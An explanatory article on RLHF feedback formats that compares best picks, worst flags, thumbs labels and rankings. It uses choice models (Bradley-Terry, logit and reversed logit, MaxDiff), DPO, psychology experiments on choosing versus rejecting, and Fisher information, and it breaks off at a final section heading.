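# Picking the best response or rejecting the worst: what each kind of feedback teaches a language model

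## What are the ways of giving feedback on a batch of responses?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, then show it example prompts and replies until it reliably answers a question instead of continuing the text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. A judge, either a person or another AI system, evaluates the model's responses, and further training makes the kind of response the judge favours more likely. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good response, but telling a good response from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

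Judges often see a batch, meaning several responses to the same prompt. They can give feedback by picking the best response, picking the worst, approving or disapproving of each one, or ranking the whole batch.

### One batch, four kinds of label

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the model produces four responses. A gives the correct steps clearly, B is correct but rambling, C is a single line that would help a little, and D recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. We can represent how good the judge finds each response with a number called its utility, which is 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −4 for D. These numbers are a modelling device, and the judge never writes them down. Much of learning from feedback involves estimating something like them from the judge's labels.

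| Format | Question to the judge | Label on this batch | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pick | Which is best? | A | The order of B, C and D |
| Worst flag | Which is worst? | D | The order of A, B and C |
| Thumbs label | Is this response good? (once per response) | Up for A and B, down for D; C depends on where the judge sets the bar | The order among the ups and among the downs |
| Ranking | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C, D | The size of the gaps |

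Researchers have long collected feedback by asking people to pick the best response in a batch. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people choose the best of four continuations of a passage. About 5,000 picks were enough to teach a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write in a requested style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers offered four options because a judge has to read and understand the prompt only once, however many responses follow it.

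Rankings became prominent with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes how labelers ordered several responses by overall quality; Lambert puts the number at four to nine per prompt. Thumbs labels come mostly from the up and down buttons in chat products. Flagging the worst response is rare. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists pairs, rankings and best-of-k queries as the comparison formats in use, but not worst-of-k queries.

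A ranking of four responses settles six pairs (A over B, A over C and so on), and a ranking of nine settles 36. A ranking therefore includes both the best pick and the worst flag, but it is more work for the judge, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Even best picks are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on some of their four-way choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

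### Why two responses are a special case

When a batch has only two responses, picking the best gives the same label as rejecting the worst. If the responses are A and D, both record that A is better than D. Most preference data consists of pairs, so the difference between the two kinds of feedback rarely comes up in practice.

The two labels give different information once a batch has at least three responses. With A, B and D in the batch, picking A as the best shows that A beats the other two, but not that D's toxic advice is worse than B's rambling. Flagging D as the worst shows that, but not whether A is better than B. In a batch of k responses, each label determines the order of k − 1 of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the only pair they share is the best and the worst. With four responses, each label covers three of the six pairs. With ten, each covers nine of 45, so most of the ordering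 stays unknown whichever label is used.

### From label to behaviour

The simplest way to use a label is to train directly on the selected responses. Lambert describes the common version, rejection sampling, in which a developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps the top ones, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, just as it earlier imitated worked examples. A reward model, described below, usually does the selecting, but a person's best pick can be used instead. In the carpet example, the model would learn to imitate A. A worst flag doesn't identify a response to imitate, but a developer can discard D and train on the other three.

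The other route goes through a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to give any response a score. This requires an assumption about how utilities produce choices. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = σ(u(A) − u(B))

Here u is utility and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance that the judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their utilities. A's utility is 1 higher than B's, so the judge prefers A to B about 73% of the time. A's utility is 6 higher than D's, so the judge prefers A to D more than 99% of the time. Other choice models extend this idea to picks from three or more responses.

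To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the differences between its scores match the judges' choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response). Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. It writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The advantage of this method is that the reward model can score responses no judge ever saw, but the scores may be badly wrong on text unlike anything in the labelled data.

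Developers guard against this by penalising distance from the reference model, the language model as it was before feedback training. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which averages the natural logarithm of a ratio over the trained model's responses. The ratio is the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, and the result is in nats. In a simplified case where the reference model produces only A, B, C and D, each a quarter of the time, a trained model that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 4, or about 1.39 nats. One that never produces D and keeps the other three equally likely has a KL divergence of log(4/3), or about 0.29 nats. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

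Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective's known solution: the ideal trained model gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that a response's reward equals β·log(trained probability / reference probability), plus an amount that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so the shared amount cancels. What is left is a loss that involves only the language model and its reference:

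loss = −log σ( β·log[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β·log[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] )

where p is a response's probability under the model in training and q its probability under the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more, relative to where it started, than the rejected response does. At the start p equals q and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A while halving that of D, the loss on that pair drops only to about 0.63, so a small β leaves a strong incentive to keep moving. Updates are largest for pairs the model currently has in the wrong order. Only the gap counts, however, and Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in practice, with the rejected response simply falling further.

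DPO trains on pairs of responses, so a label on a larger batch must first be converted into pairs. In the example, picking A as the best gives A over B, A over C and A over D. Flagging D as the worst gives A over D, B over D and C over D. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels don't form pairs by themselves, so they need a different loss, such as the one in KTO, a method for responses labelled individually.

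### Relative and absolute labels

Best picks, worst flags and rankings are relative labels, so they contain no information about whether a whole batch is good or bad. Adding 10 to every utility in the carpet batch, or subtracting 10, leaves every probability in the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma that also covers rankings, saying that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce identical preferences. A batch with utilities −8, −9, −10 and −14, in which every response is dangerous, therefore yields the same labels as the original. A chosen response is only better than the others in its batch, and a judge who must flag a worst response flags one even when all four are fine.

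Thumbs labels are absolute, so the dangerous batch would get four thumbs down and a batch of excellent responses four thumbs up. But they are harder to apply consistently than comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that feedback on a single response has nothing to anchor it, so the judge has to hold the same standard from one response to the next. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people asked for an absolute number could not make fine distinctions reliably, which is partly why they settled on best picks. A thumbs label requires less precision than a number, but it still depends on a standard that may drift over an afternoon or differ between two judges who would rank the batch identically.

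Relative labels also don't record how strong a preference is. "A over B" and "A over D" look the same in the data, although one gap is six times the other. The Bradley-Terry model can recover the difference from how often judges prefer each response, since judges who repeatedly compare A with B will sometimes prefer B. But this takes many judgments, and it works only if the judges' errors follow the pattern the model assumes. Casper and colleagues give an example where they don't, in which one option is always worth 1 to the judge. Another is worth 10, but the judge recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth 0. The judge therefore prefers the first option 60% of the time, even though the second has an average judged value of 4.

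Whether A is picked as best depends partly on which three responses happened to come with it. A quantile removes this luck by comparing a response with everything the reference model might have written for the prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines it as the probability that a new response from the reference model scores no higher. A response at quantile 0.95 is better than about 95% of the reference model's responses. Raw reward scores lack this common scale, so the same score can mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) compared the scores and ranks of 100 reference-model responses for ten prompts, using a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness. On most prompts the scores and ranks diverged, by an amount that varied by prompt.

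Quantiles also lose information that matters for safety, because they give a response's rank but not how much better or worse it is than the others. If one response in a hundred resembles D, all such responses fall below quantile 0.01, whether their advice is slightly wrong or lethal. This region, the lower tail, is the small share of responses that are worst by the judge's standard, including the harmful ones.

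### The question, the responses and the use of the label

Feedback methods vary independently in the question put to the judge, the responses the judge sees, and what training does with the label. Descriptions of these methods often blur the three, but Casper and colleagues separate them in their formal account. For example, in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, an AI judge gives each response an absolute rating. Developers then pair the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, which turns the absolute ratings into relative training data.

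Sometimes the responses are labeled with hardly any judging. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a large Qwen model, and the rejected ones came from a Qwen model about one fiftieth its size. The labels therefore depended mostly on which model wrote each response, so results from such data aren't evidence of how people pick or reject.

The choice of responses to show people can matter as much as the question they are asked. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser on best picks among responses from the original model only, and another with fresh responses collected as training went on. The question and the loss were the same, yet people preferred the second summariser 71% of the time on one dataset of online posts. Fresh responses made little difference on the simpler style tasks. Matrenok and colleagues describe a related problem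 with fixed pairs. Both responses may be better than what the model currently writes, and training then lowers the probability of a response that the model would have done well to imitate.

Small batches usually contain no examples of a rare harm. If one response in a hundred resembles D, about 96% of four-response batches contain no such response. The judge still has to flag something, so it flags a response like C. Developers can't fix this by rewording the question; they would have to show the judge larger batches or search for prompts that elicit the harmful responses.

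## Do people pick the best and reject the worst by the same standard?

With only two responses, picking the best is logically the same as flagging the worst, but judges may look for merits when they pick and faults when they reject, and many responses have plenty of both. If judges' verdicts depend on which question they are asked, best picks and worst flags from the same people will teach a reward model different values. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, using parents, holidays and lotteries rather than model responses.

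### Options that people both choose and reject

The psychologist Eldar Shafir ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993). In one, participants imagined serving on a jury deciding custody of an only child. Parent A was unremarkable, with average income, health and working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Some participants said which parent they would award custody to, and others said which parent they would deny it to.

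In the first group, 64% of people awarded custody to B, and in the second, 55% denied it to B. These figures add up to 119%. If both groups had used the same standard, the total would have been about 100%, because anyone who would award custody to B would deny it to A.

Shafir called B the enriched option, because it had more strengths and more weaknesses, and A the impoverished one. He proposed that people give more weight to features that suit the task, which he called compatibility. Someone awarding custody looks for a reason in favour, such as B's bond with the child, while someone denying it looks for a reason against, such as B's travel. A offers few reasons of either kind. The equivalent for a language model might be a choice between a long, expert response with one serious mistake and a short, bland one.

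In all eight of Shafir's problems, the total for the enriched option was between 110% and 125%. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues gave the same eight problems, in the original wording, to 1,026 people recruited online (*Accentuation and compatibility*, 2021). Each person either chose an option in every problem or rejected one in every problem. The table shows how often people chose and rejected the enriched option in the seven problems that had two options.

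| Problem | 1993: chose / rejected | 1993 total | 2021: chose / rejected | 2021 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% / 55% | 119% | 54% / 48% | 102% |
| Holiday | 67% / 48% | 115% | 44% / 51% | 96% |
| University course | 75% / 35% | 110% | 55% / 41% | 95% |
| First lottery pair | 75% / 50% | 125% | 82% / 31% | 113% |
| Second lottery pair | 77% / 40% | 117% | 85% / 33% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 72% / 45% | 117% | 56% / 47% | 103% |
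| Election | 21% / 92% | 113% | 9% / 71% | 80% |

Shafir's result was replicated only in the two lottery pairs. The election problem and the eighth problem, a choice among three lotteries, showed the opposite effect, and the remaining four showed no clear effect. The average effect across all eight problems was −0.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in the original study.

Another large replication, *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), had already put the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. It found a small effect in the direction opposite to Shafir's, as quoted in *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

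Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the original materials were out of date. They asked online participants to rate each parental attribute from −5 to 5. Participants rated several of parent A's supposedly neutral attributes quite positively, including average working hours, which scored about 2. Frequent work travel was rated neutral in 2017 and negative again in 2022, after the pandemic. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new custody problems, using current ratings to choose attributes that fit the original design. In the first, with 552 participants, 71% of those awarding custody gave it to the enriched parent and 57% of those denying custody denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. In the second, the total was 119%, the same as in 1993.

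The replicators, Chandrashekar and Feldman, were not persuaded, and pointed out in *On the process and value of direct close replications* (2025) that the 1993 paper contains no ratings of the attributes, so there is no baseline for measuring a change. In the original check, at least 85% of a separate group of 26 people thought the enriched option had more reasons both for and against it. Shafir and Cheek had also revised only one of the eight problems, without preregistering how neutral or negative an attribute had to be. If the effect appears only after someone tunes the attributes to the time and place, it is of little use for predicting what people will do elsewhere.

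The new custody problems are good evidence that people can choose and reject the same option, and a developer has no reason to dismiss the possibility. But Shafir and Cheek built those options to produce the effect. Nobody tunes the responses in a batch this way, so we can't tell from the experiments how often an ordinary batch would contain a pair of responses that produces it.

### Noisier rejections

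The 2021 data contain a different pattern from Shafir's. In six of the seven two-option problems, rejecters were closer to an even split than choosers. In the second lottery pair, for example, 85% of choosers picked the enriched lottery, while 67% of rejecters kept it. In the election, 9% of choosers picked the enriched candidate, while 29% of rejecters kept that candidate.

Chandrashekar and colleagues connect this with accentuation, an idea the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. In his account, people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options seem larger when they choose. The majority favoring the better option overall is therefore larger when people choose than when they reject, whether or not that option is enriched. A simpler explanation is that rejecting is harder, so people have less attention left for comparing the options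 and make more mistakes.

*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) shows that errors alone can make the share of people who choose an option and the share who reject it add up to something other than 100%. Suppose that 50 + x percent of people prefer option A and that choosers report this accurately. Rejecters make more errors, which move their answers r points towards an even split, so 50 − x + r percent reject A instead of 50 − x. The two shares then add up to 100 + r. The popular option appears to be both chosen and rejected too often, although nobody has weighed its good and bad features differently in the two tasks. In Shafir's problems the enriched option was usually the popular one, so compatibility and noise mostly predict the same results.

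The Bradley-Terry formula converts these percentages into differences in utility. An 85% majority corresponds to a gap of about 1.75 between the two lotteries, and a 67% majority to a gap of 0.69. In the election, the enriched candidate was 2.28 behind when people chose and 0.89 behind when they rejected. In both cases, the gap implied by rejecting was about 0.4 times the gap implied by choosing. In the first lottery pair, it was about half.

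Misread instructions alone could account for the results in these three problems, if between a fifth and a quarter of rejecters clicked the option they wanted to keep. Shafir and Cheek also give simple response errors a significant role. Such misreading would damage worst flags more than ordinary noise does, because a judge who misreads the question flags a favourite, while a tired judge mostly confuses responses of similar quality.

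Neither kind of error explains everything, though. Errors can shrink a majority, but they can't turn it into a minority unless most people get the question wrong. In Shafir and Cheek's first new problem, 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent, yet only 43% of rejecters let that parent keep it. If the participants split evenly between the two questions, 57% rejection is about 2.3 standard errors above half, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. Ganzach writes that accentuation accounts for the 1993 results as well as compatibility does. The 1993 election is an exception, because 21% voted for the enriched candidate, but only 8% spared that candidate when asked to vote against someone. Noise or accentuation would have made the candidate do better among rejecters. Ganzach calls for a registered experiment in which the enriched options are the less attractive ones, since accentuation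 and compatibility predict opposite results only in that case.

The overall quality of the options also matters. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* found that people judged attributes more sharply when the task matched the options, that is, when they selected from good options or rejected from bad ones. Su and Shenhav (2026), in *Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting*, found a related pattern in an election game. Participants gave their views on 13 political issues, and the researchers used those views to invent pairs of candidates whom each participant would like or dislike to a known degree. One group voted for the better candidate, the other voted against the worse one, and anyone could skip a ballot.

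In an earlier manuscript of the study, Su and Shenhav report that for the least appealing quarter of pairs, people skipped 82.8% of ballots when voting for a candidate and 27.6% when voting against one. In a second experiment, which offered "no vote" alongside the two candidates, the figures were 86.0% and 25.2%. For the most appealing quarter, people skipped more often when voting against a candidate (31.6%) than when voting for one (5.5%). People also decided fastest when picking from two good candidates or rejecting from two bad ones.

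If judges in a labelling project can skip batches and behave like these voters, a project that asks for the best response will lose many of the batches in which every response is bad, and one that asks for the worst will lose batches in which every response is good. The missing labels would bias the data even if every judge who did answer was perfectly consistent.

The same study measured consistency directly, though imperfectly. When people voted for a candidate, their choice matched their own stated views on 79.0% of ballots, compared with 72.7% when they voted against one. People voting against look less reliable, but they also voted on many unappealing pairs that the other group skipped, so the two groups did not judge the same set of pairs. Participants in all of these experiments also judged short descriptions, without the written guidelines and practice that professional labellers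 have. It is reasonable to start by assuming that worst flags are less reliable than best picks, but the gap could be much larger or smaller.

### The logit and its mirror image

If judges apply a single standard, apart from random variation, we need a choice model to predict their labels. But the natural model of how they pick the best response conflicts with the natural model of how they flag the worst.

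The usual starting point is an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. It states that the ratio between the chance of picking x as best and the chance of picking y as best doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. In the carpet example, a judge picks A about 2.7 times as often as B, whether or not C and D are there too. Once these ratios are fixed, the chances themselves follow, because they have to add up to one:

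P(x is picked best) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y))

The sum runs over every response in the batch, including x. This is the multinomial logit, and with two responses it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The axiom is convenient but not always plausible. In a batch with only A and B, the judge picks B 27% of the time. Under the formula, adding a near-copy of A lowers B's chance to 16%, even though a judge who prefers B to A should also prefer B to the near-copy. Responses to one prompt from one model often resemble each other, so this case is realistic.

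Luce's reasoning works just as well for rejection. If the ratio between the chances of flagging x and flagging y is what stays fixed, the result is the reversed logit, in which every utility changes sign:

P(x is flagged worst) = exp(−u(x)) / Σ exp(−u(y))

With two responses, the reversed logit also gives the Bradley-Terry model, so no amount of pairwise data can show whether a judge follows the logit or the reversed logit. Their predictions differ only in batches of three or more responses.

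de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and Best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, derive this from a single assumption. At any given moment the judge has a strict ranking of the responses, and the ranking may vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Take a batch of B, C and D. D is worst unless it beats B or beats C. To get the chance that it beats at least one of them, we add the two separate chances and subtract the overlap, which is the chance that D beats both. Therefore:

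P(D is worst) = 1 − P(D over B) − P(D over C) + P(D is best of the three)

Under the logit this is 1 − 0.0067 − 0.0180 + 0.0049, or about 0.980. For a larger batch, the same inclusion-exclusion argument gives:

P(x is worst) = Σ (−1)^|S| · P(x beats everything in S)

Here S runs over every set of other responses, |S| is its size, and the empty set contributes 1. With all four carpet responses, the terms for D are 1 − 0.0272 + 0.0089 − 0.0016, which again sum to 0.980. Swapping "best" and "worst" gives the formula in the other direction. The best-pick probabilities for every possible subset therefore determine all the worst-flag probabilities, and vice versa.

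The percentages in Shafir's experiments test the simplest case of this identity, in which there are only two options and the chances of choosing and rejecting the same option add up to 100%. A total of 128% means that no single distribution of rankings, however erratic, fits both groups of people.

For the carpet batch, with utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −4, the two models give these probabilities:

| Response | Picked best, logit | Flagged worst, logit | Picked best, reversed logit | Flagged worst, reversed logit |
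|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.664 | 0.0003 | 0.702 | 0.0024 |
| B | 0.244 | 0.0030 | 0.245 | 0.0066 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.0166 | 0.053 | 0.0178 |
| D | 0.0016 | 0.980 | 0.0000017 | 0.973 |

The two models give nearly the same probability that the judge will flag D, 0.980 and 0.973. But the judge will pick D as best about once in 600 batches under the logit and about once in 575,000 under the reversed logit.

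The reason is the kind of error each model assumes. In the logit, a judge adds a random error to each response's utility. The errors come from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a bad response occasionally looks much better than it is. The reversed logit flips the sign of the errors, so good responses sometimes look much worse than they are, but bad ones almost never look much better. D can then be picked as best only if A, B and C all look much worse than they are at the same time. If D's utility were another point lower, D would be picked as best about 2.7 times less often under the logit and about 20 times less often under the reversed logit.

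For harmful responses, the choice between the logit and the reversed logit depends on what mistakes judges make. The logit's assumption is closer if fluent, confident text occasionally fools the judge, while the reversed logit fits a judge who never mistakes dangerous advice for good advice but sometimes dislikes a good response. Developers can't tell which model is right from the pairwise data they usually collect.

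### Why a judge can't follow both rules

De Palma and Kilani prove that the logit for best picks and the reversed logit for worst flags can both describe the same judge only if that judge chooses completely at random. A developer with both kinds of label might want to use the two together, since each looks reasonable and both agree with Bradley-Terry on pairs.

The proof needs only three responses. Write b for the weight that a response has in the logit and w for its weight in the reversed logit. For any pair, both formulas must give the same probability that x beats y:

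b(x) / [b(x) + b(y)] = w(y) / [w(x) + w(y)]

This forces w to be proportional to 1/b. A response that is three times as likely to win a pair as to lose it has to be three times less likely to be the rejected one. Now bring in a third response, z. The inclusion-exclusion identity gives the chance that x is worst in terms of b, while the reversed logit gives the same chance in terms of 1/b. Setting the two equal and simplifying leaves a product of two factors that must be zero:

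[b(y)·b(z) − b(x)²] × (a positive number) = 0

So b(x)² = b(y)·b(z). Since b is the exponential of utility, x's utility must be the average of the other two utilities. The same argument applies to y and z. Three numbers can each be the average of the other two only if all three are equal. The same holds for every other group of three, so all the responses in the batch have equal utility. Each response in a batch of k therefore has a 1/k chance of being picked and a 1/k chance of being flagged.

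The carpet batch without D illustrates the conflict. The judge flags C with probability 0.702 under the logit and 0.665 under the reversed logit. The judge flags A, the best of the three, with probability 0.053 under the logit and 0.090 under the reversed logit. Both models give B the same chance of being flagged, 0.245, because its utility is halfway between those of A and C.

These differences are small enough to miss. Even if the utilities were known exactly, it would take about 300 worst flags on this batch before the data favoured the correct model by odds of 20 to 1. A real labelling project has only a few labels on each of many prompts, and it also has to estimate the utilities.

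### Using both labels in one model

To pool the labels, a developer writes one likelihood, meaning the probability of all the observed labels for a given set of utilities, and looks for the utilities that make it largest. With the logit for best picks and the reversed logit for worst flags, its logarithm is:

Σ over best picks [u(best) − log Σ exp(u)] + Σ over worst flags [−u(worst) − log Σ exp(−u)]

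This is easy to compute, and a computer will find a maximum. But by the theorem, no judge with a single distribution of rankings could produce labels that fit both halves unless all the responses were equally good. The estimated utilities are therefore a compromise between two incompatible descriptions of the judge. The small differences above suggest that the compromise does little harm in ordinary cases, but it makes the model unreliable on rare events, such as a judge picking D as best.

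A developer can avoid the conflict by keeping the logit for best picks and using the inclusion-exclusion formula for worst flags. That formula has 8 terms for a batch of four and 512 for a batch of ten, so it's practical for the batch sizes developers use. A developer who trusts the reversed logit more can keep it for worst flags and use the formula for best picks. Both versions assume that asking for the best or the worst doesn't affect how the judge ranks the responses.

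Researchers in marketing, health and transport have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere pioneered, participants mark the best and worst of a set of options. With four options, the two marks show which option is preferred in five of the six pairs. According to de Palma and Kilani, most software for analysing such data uses a model called MaxDiff. MaxDiff multiplies the logit probability of the best pick by the reversed-logit probability of the worst pick among the remaining options. For A as best and D as worst, this gives 0.664 × 0.976, or 0.648.

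With three options, MaxDiff is fully consistent with the logit, because removing the best leaves two options, and the formulas agree on two. With four or more, MaxDiff only approximates that consistency. Summed over all possible best picks, D's chance of being flagged as worst is 0.976 under MaxDiff, between the 0.973 of the reversed logit and the 0.980 that consistency with MaxDiff's own best picks would require.

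De Palma and Kilani offer an exact replacement. If the best picks come from logit-type random utilities, the chance of a particular best-worst pair is the logit chance of the best pick multiplied by the chance that the other response is flagged as worst among the rest, which is calculated by inclusion-exclusion. For A and D this is 0.651, so the correction is slight in this example. They prove that the result still holds under a certain kind of correlation between the judge's errors, and they suggest comparing the new models with MaxDiff on real data.

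The psychological evidence suggests a larger correction. If rejecting is noisier than choosing, a pooled model should multiply the utilities by a separate factor, estimated from the data, when it predicts worst flags. A factor of 0.4, as in two of the 2021 problems, would cut the reversed-logit chance of flagging D from 97% to 70%. The 0.4 comes from online participants judging lotteries and politicians, so it only illustrates how large the effect could be. Because of the extra mistakes, a model without the factor will underestimate the differences in quality between responses and make D look less bad than it is.

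A scaling factor can't correct for a true compatibility effect, in which judges put more weight on faults when they reject. Each response then has two utilities, one for each question, and pooling averages them. Developers can test for this before pooling by showing the same pairs of responses to two randomly assigned groups, asking one group for the better response and the other for the worse, and adding up the two shares for each response. If the total exceeds 100% only for the more popular response, that suggests noise. If a response has a striking merit and a striking fault, and most of one group picks it as better while most of the other picks it as worse, the groups are applying different standards, and the developer has to decide which one the model should learn.

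## How much does one label reveal about good and bad responses?

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, such as a response's utility. It depends on how much the probabilities of the possible labels change when that number changes slightly. Counting a judge's picks is a good way to estimate a response's utility if a slightly better response would be picked noticeably more often, but it is nearly useless if the judge would almost never pick the response either way.

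### Information in a pick or a flag

Take one response, and let p be the chance that the judge picks it as best under the logit. If we raise its utility slightly, the log-probability of the label we observed changes at a rate of 1 − p if the judge picked this response and −p if the judge picked another. Fisher information is the average square of that rate:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The formula also holds for worst flags, with p as the chance that the judge flags the response, because reversing the logit changes the sign of both rates and squaring removes the sign. The information is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the label becomes predictable.

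In the carpet batch, a best pick gives 0.223 units of information about A, the excellent response, about 93 times as much as the 0.0024 units from a worst flag. For D, the harmful response, a worst flag gives 0.026 units, about 16 times as much as the 0.0016 units from a best pick. These figures come from applying the formula to invented utilities, not from measurements of real judges.

Information adds up over independent labels, and the standard error of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If we knew the other three utilities, estimating D's with a standard error of half a point would take about 150 worst flags or 2,400 best picks on the same batch. For A, it would take about 18 best picks or 1,700 worst flags. In practice we have to estimate all the utilities together, and only the differences between them matter. For the gap between D and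 C, a worst flag then gives about 11 times as much information as a best pick (0.0175 versus 0.0016).

The ratio of 16 also combines two models, and de Palma and Kilani proved that no single judge can follow both. If the judge follows the logit for both best picks and worst flags, a worst flag provides 0.020 of information about D, or 12 times as much as a best pick. If the judge follows the reversed logit for both, they almost never pick D by mistake, so a best pick provides only about 0.000015 and a worst flag provides well over a thousand times as much. Worst flags tell us more about D in every version, but how much more depends on an assumption we can't check with pairwise data.

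The best pick reveals much more about the batch as a whole than the worst flag does. The judge flags D 97% of the time, so the developer can nearly predict the flag in advance. The information about all four responses adds up to 0.05 for the worst flag and 0.49 for the best pick. Without D, the two labels are equally informative, because A, B and C are evenly spaced, which makes the labels symmetric.

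### How bad is the worst response?

If D's utility were −8 instead of −4, the judge would flag it 99.95% of the time, and the information in a worst flag would drop from 0.026 to 0.0005. It would take nearly 8,000 flags to estimate D's utility with the same standard error of half a point. Worst flags identify the worst response well, but once judges agree on which one it is, more flags add very little information about how bad it is. They carry the most information about D when its utility is about −0.4, where D is barely worse than C and the judge flags it half the time.

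A noisier judge can be more informative here. In two of the problems that Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated, people rejected as if every gap in utility were about 0.4 times as large. Applying that factor to the carpet batch raises the information about D from 0.026 to 0.034, and from 0.0005 to 0.012 when D is −8. The extra mistakes help show how large the gap is, but only if the developer knows the factor. From worst flags alone, the developer can't tell a careless judge looking at large gaps from a careful judge looking at small ones.

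Estimates are also fragile when labels are nearly certain. Moving D from −4 to −8 changes the chance of a flag by less than three percentage points, so a few misclicks can shift the estimate of D a long way. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a related result by Xu and Kankanhalli, who found that when preferences are nearly deterministic, a small disturbance can cause disproportionate changes in the model's other comparisons. They proved that a model of whole rankings is less sensitive than the Bradley-Terry model, though still fragile.

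Comparing D with a response that is about equally bad would reveal more about how bad D is. If another response had a utility of −5, a judge would prefer D to it 73% of the time, and each comparison would provide 0.197 of information about D, more than seven times as much as a worst flag on the original batch. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) make the same point in *Reviving The Classics* with the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about the ability of either.

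A reward model scores responses by their features and learns a weight for each feature, so a label on D also affects the scores of other responses that recommend mixing chemicals. Shen and colleagues show that for a linear reward model, the information in a comparison is p(1 − p) multiplied by a matrix built from the differences between the two responses' features. A useful pair is therefore one whose winner is hard to predict and whose responses differ in ways the model hasn't yet learned to weigh. They tested eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Rules that maximise this information over the whole set of pairs were among the best and most stable. Comparing responses to different prompts helped further. This could help with rare harms, since a single prompt may not produce two harmful responses to compare.

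### Thumbs labels and the judge's bar

A thumbs label has no second response, but we can model it as a comparison with an imaginary one that sits exactly at the judge's bar for a good response:

P(thumbs up for x) = σ(u(x) − t)

Here t is the utility at which the judge is equally likely to approve or disapprove. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this model, which also covers numerical ratings and estimates t from the data along with the utilities. Because t is the same for every rating, ratings and comparisons are on one scale.

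The information about a response is again p(1 − p), where p is now the chance of a thumbs up, so it is highest for responses near the bar. With the bar at 0, C has an even chance of a thumbs up and its label carries 0.25, while B's carries 0.197, A's 0.105 and D's 0.018. A judge who approves of nearly everything above the bar gives little help in separating good responses from excellent ones. Fageot and colleagues call this saturation and, because of it, recommend comparisons for ordering the best items.

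Developers can move the bar by changing the question. If they ask whether a response is safe enough to show anyone, the bar might be at −4, and a thumbs label on D would carry 0.25, nearly ten times as much as a worst flag. The label on A would carry only 0.0025. Best picks and worst flags don't offer this control, because the other responses in the batch set the standard. But the judge has to apply the new bar consistently, and inconsistent judging is the usual weakness of thumbs labels.

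When every option is far above or far below a person's bar for a yes, they tend to give all of them the same vote. In a survey of 388 Australians, described by Carson and Louviere in *When the ayes don't have it*, each person voted yes or no on 16 possible emissions trading schemes. About a quarter gave the same vote all 16 times, so their votes didn't show which features they preferred. Another 24% gave the same vote almost every time. Overall, schemes starting in 2010 received 53% support and those starting in 2012 received 48%, which made the start date look almost unimportant.

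The same people also marked the best and worst feature of each scheme. They marked a 2010 start date as the best feature 33% of the time and as the worst 17% of the time. For a 2012 start date, the figures were 14% and 36%. People cared about the date, but few cared enough to change their vote. The participants were choosing among features of one option, which is not quite the same as picking from a batch of responses. But a developer faces the same problem when a user gives every response a thumbs up, because the ratings don't show which responses the user prefers.

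### A ranking as a series of picks

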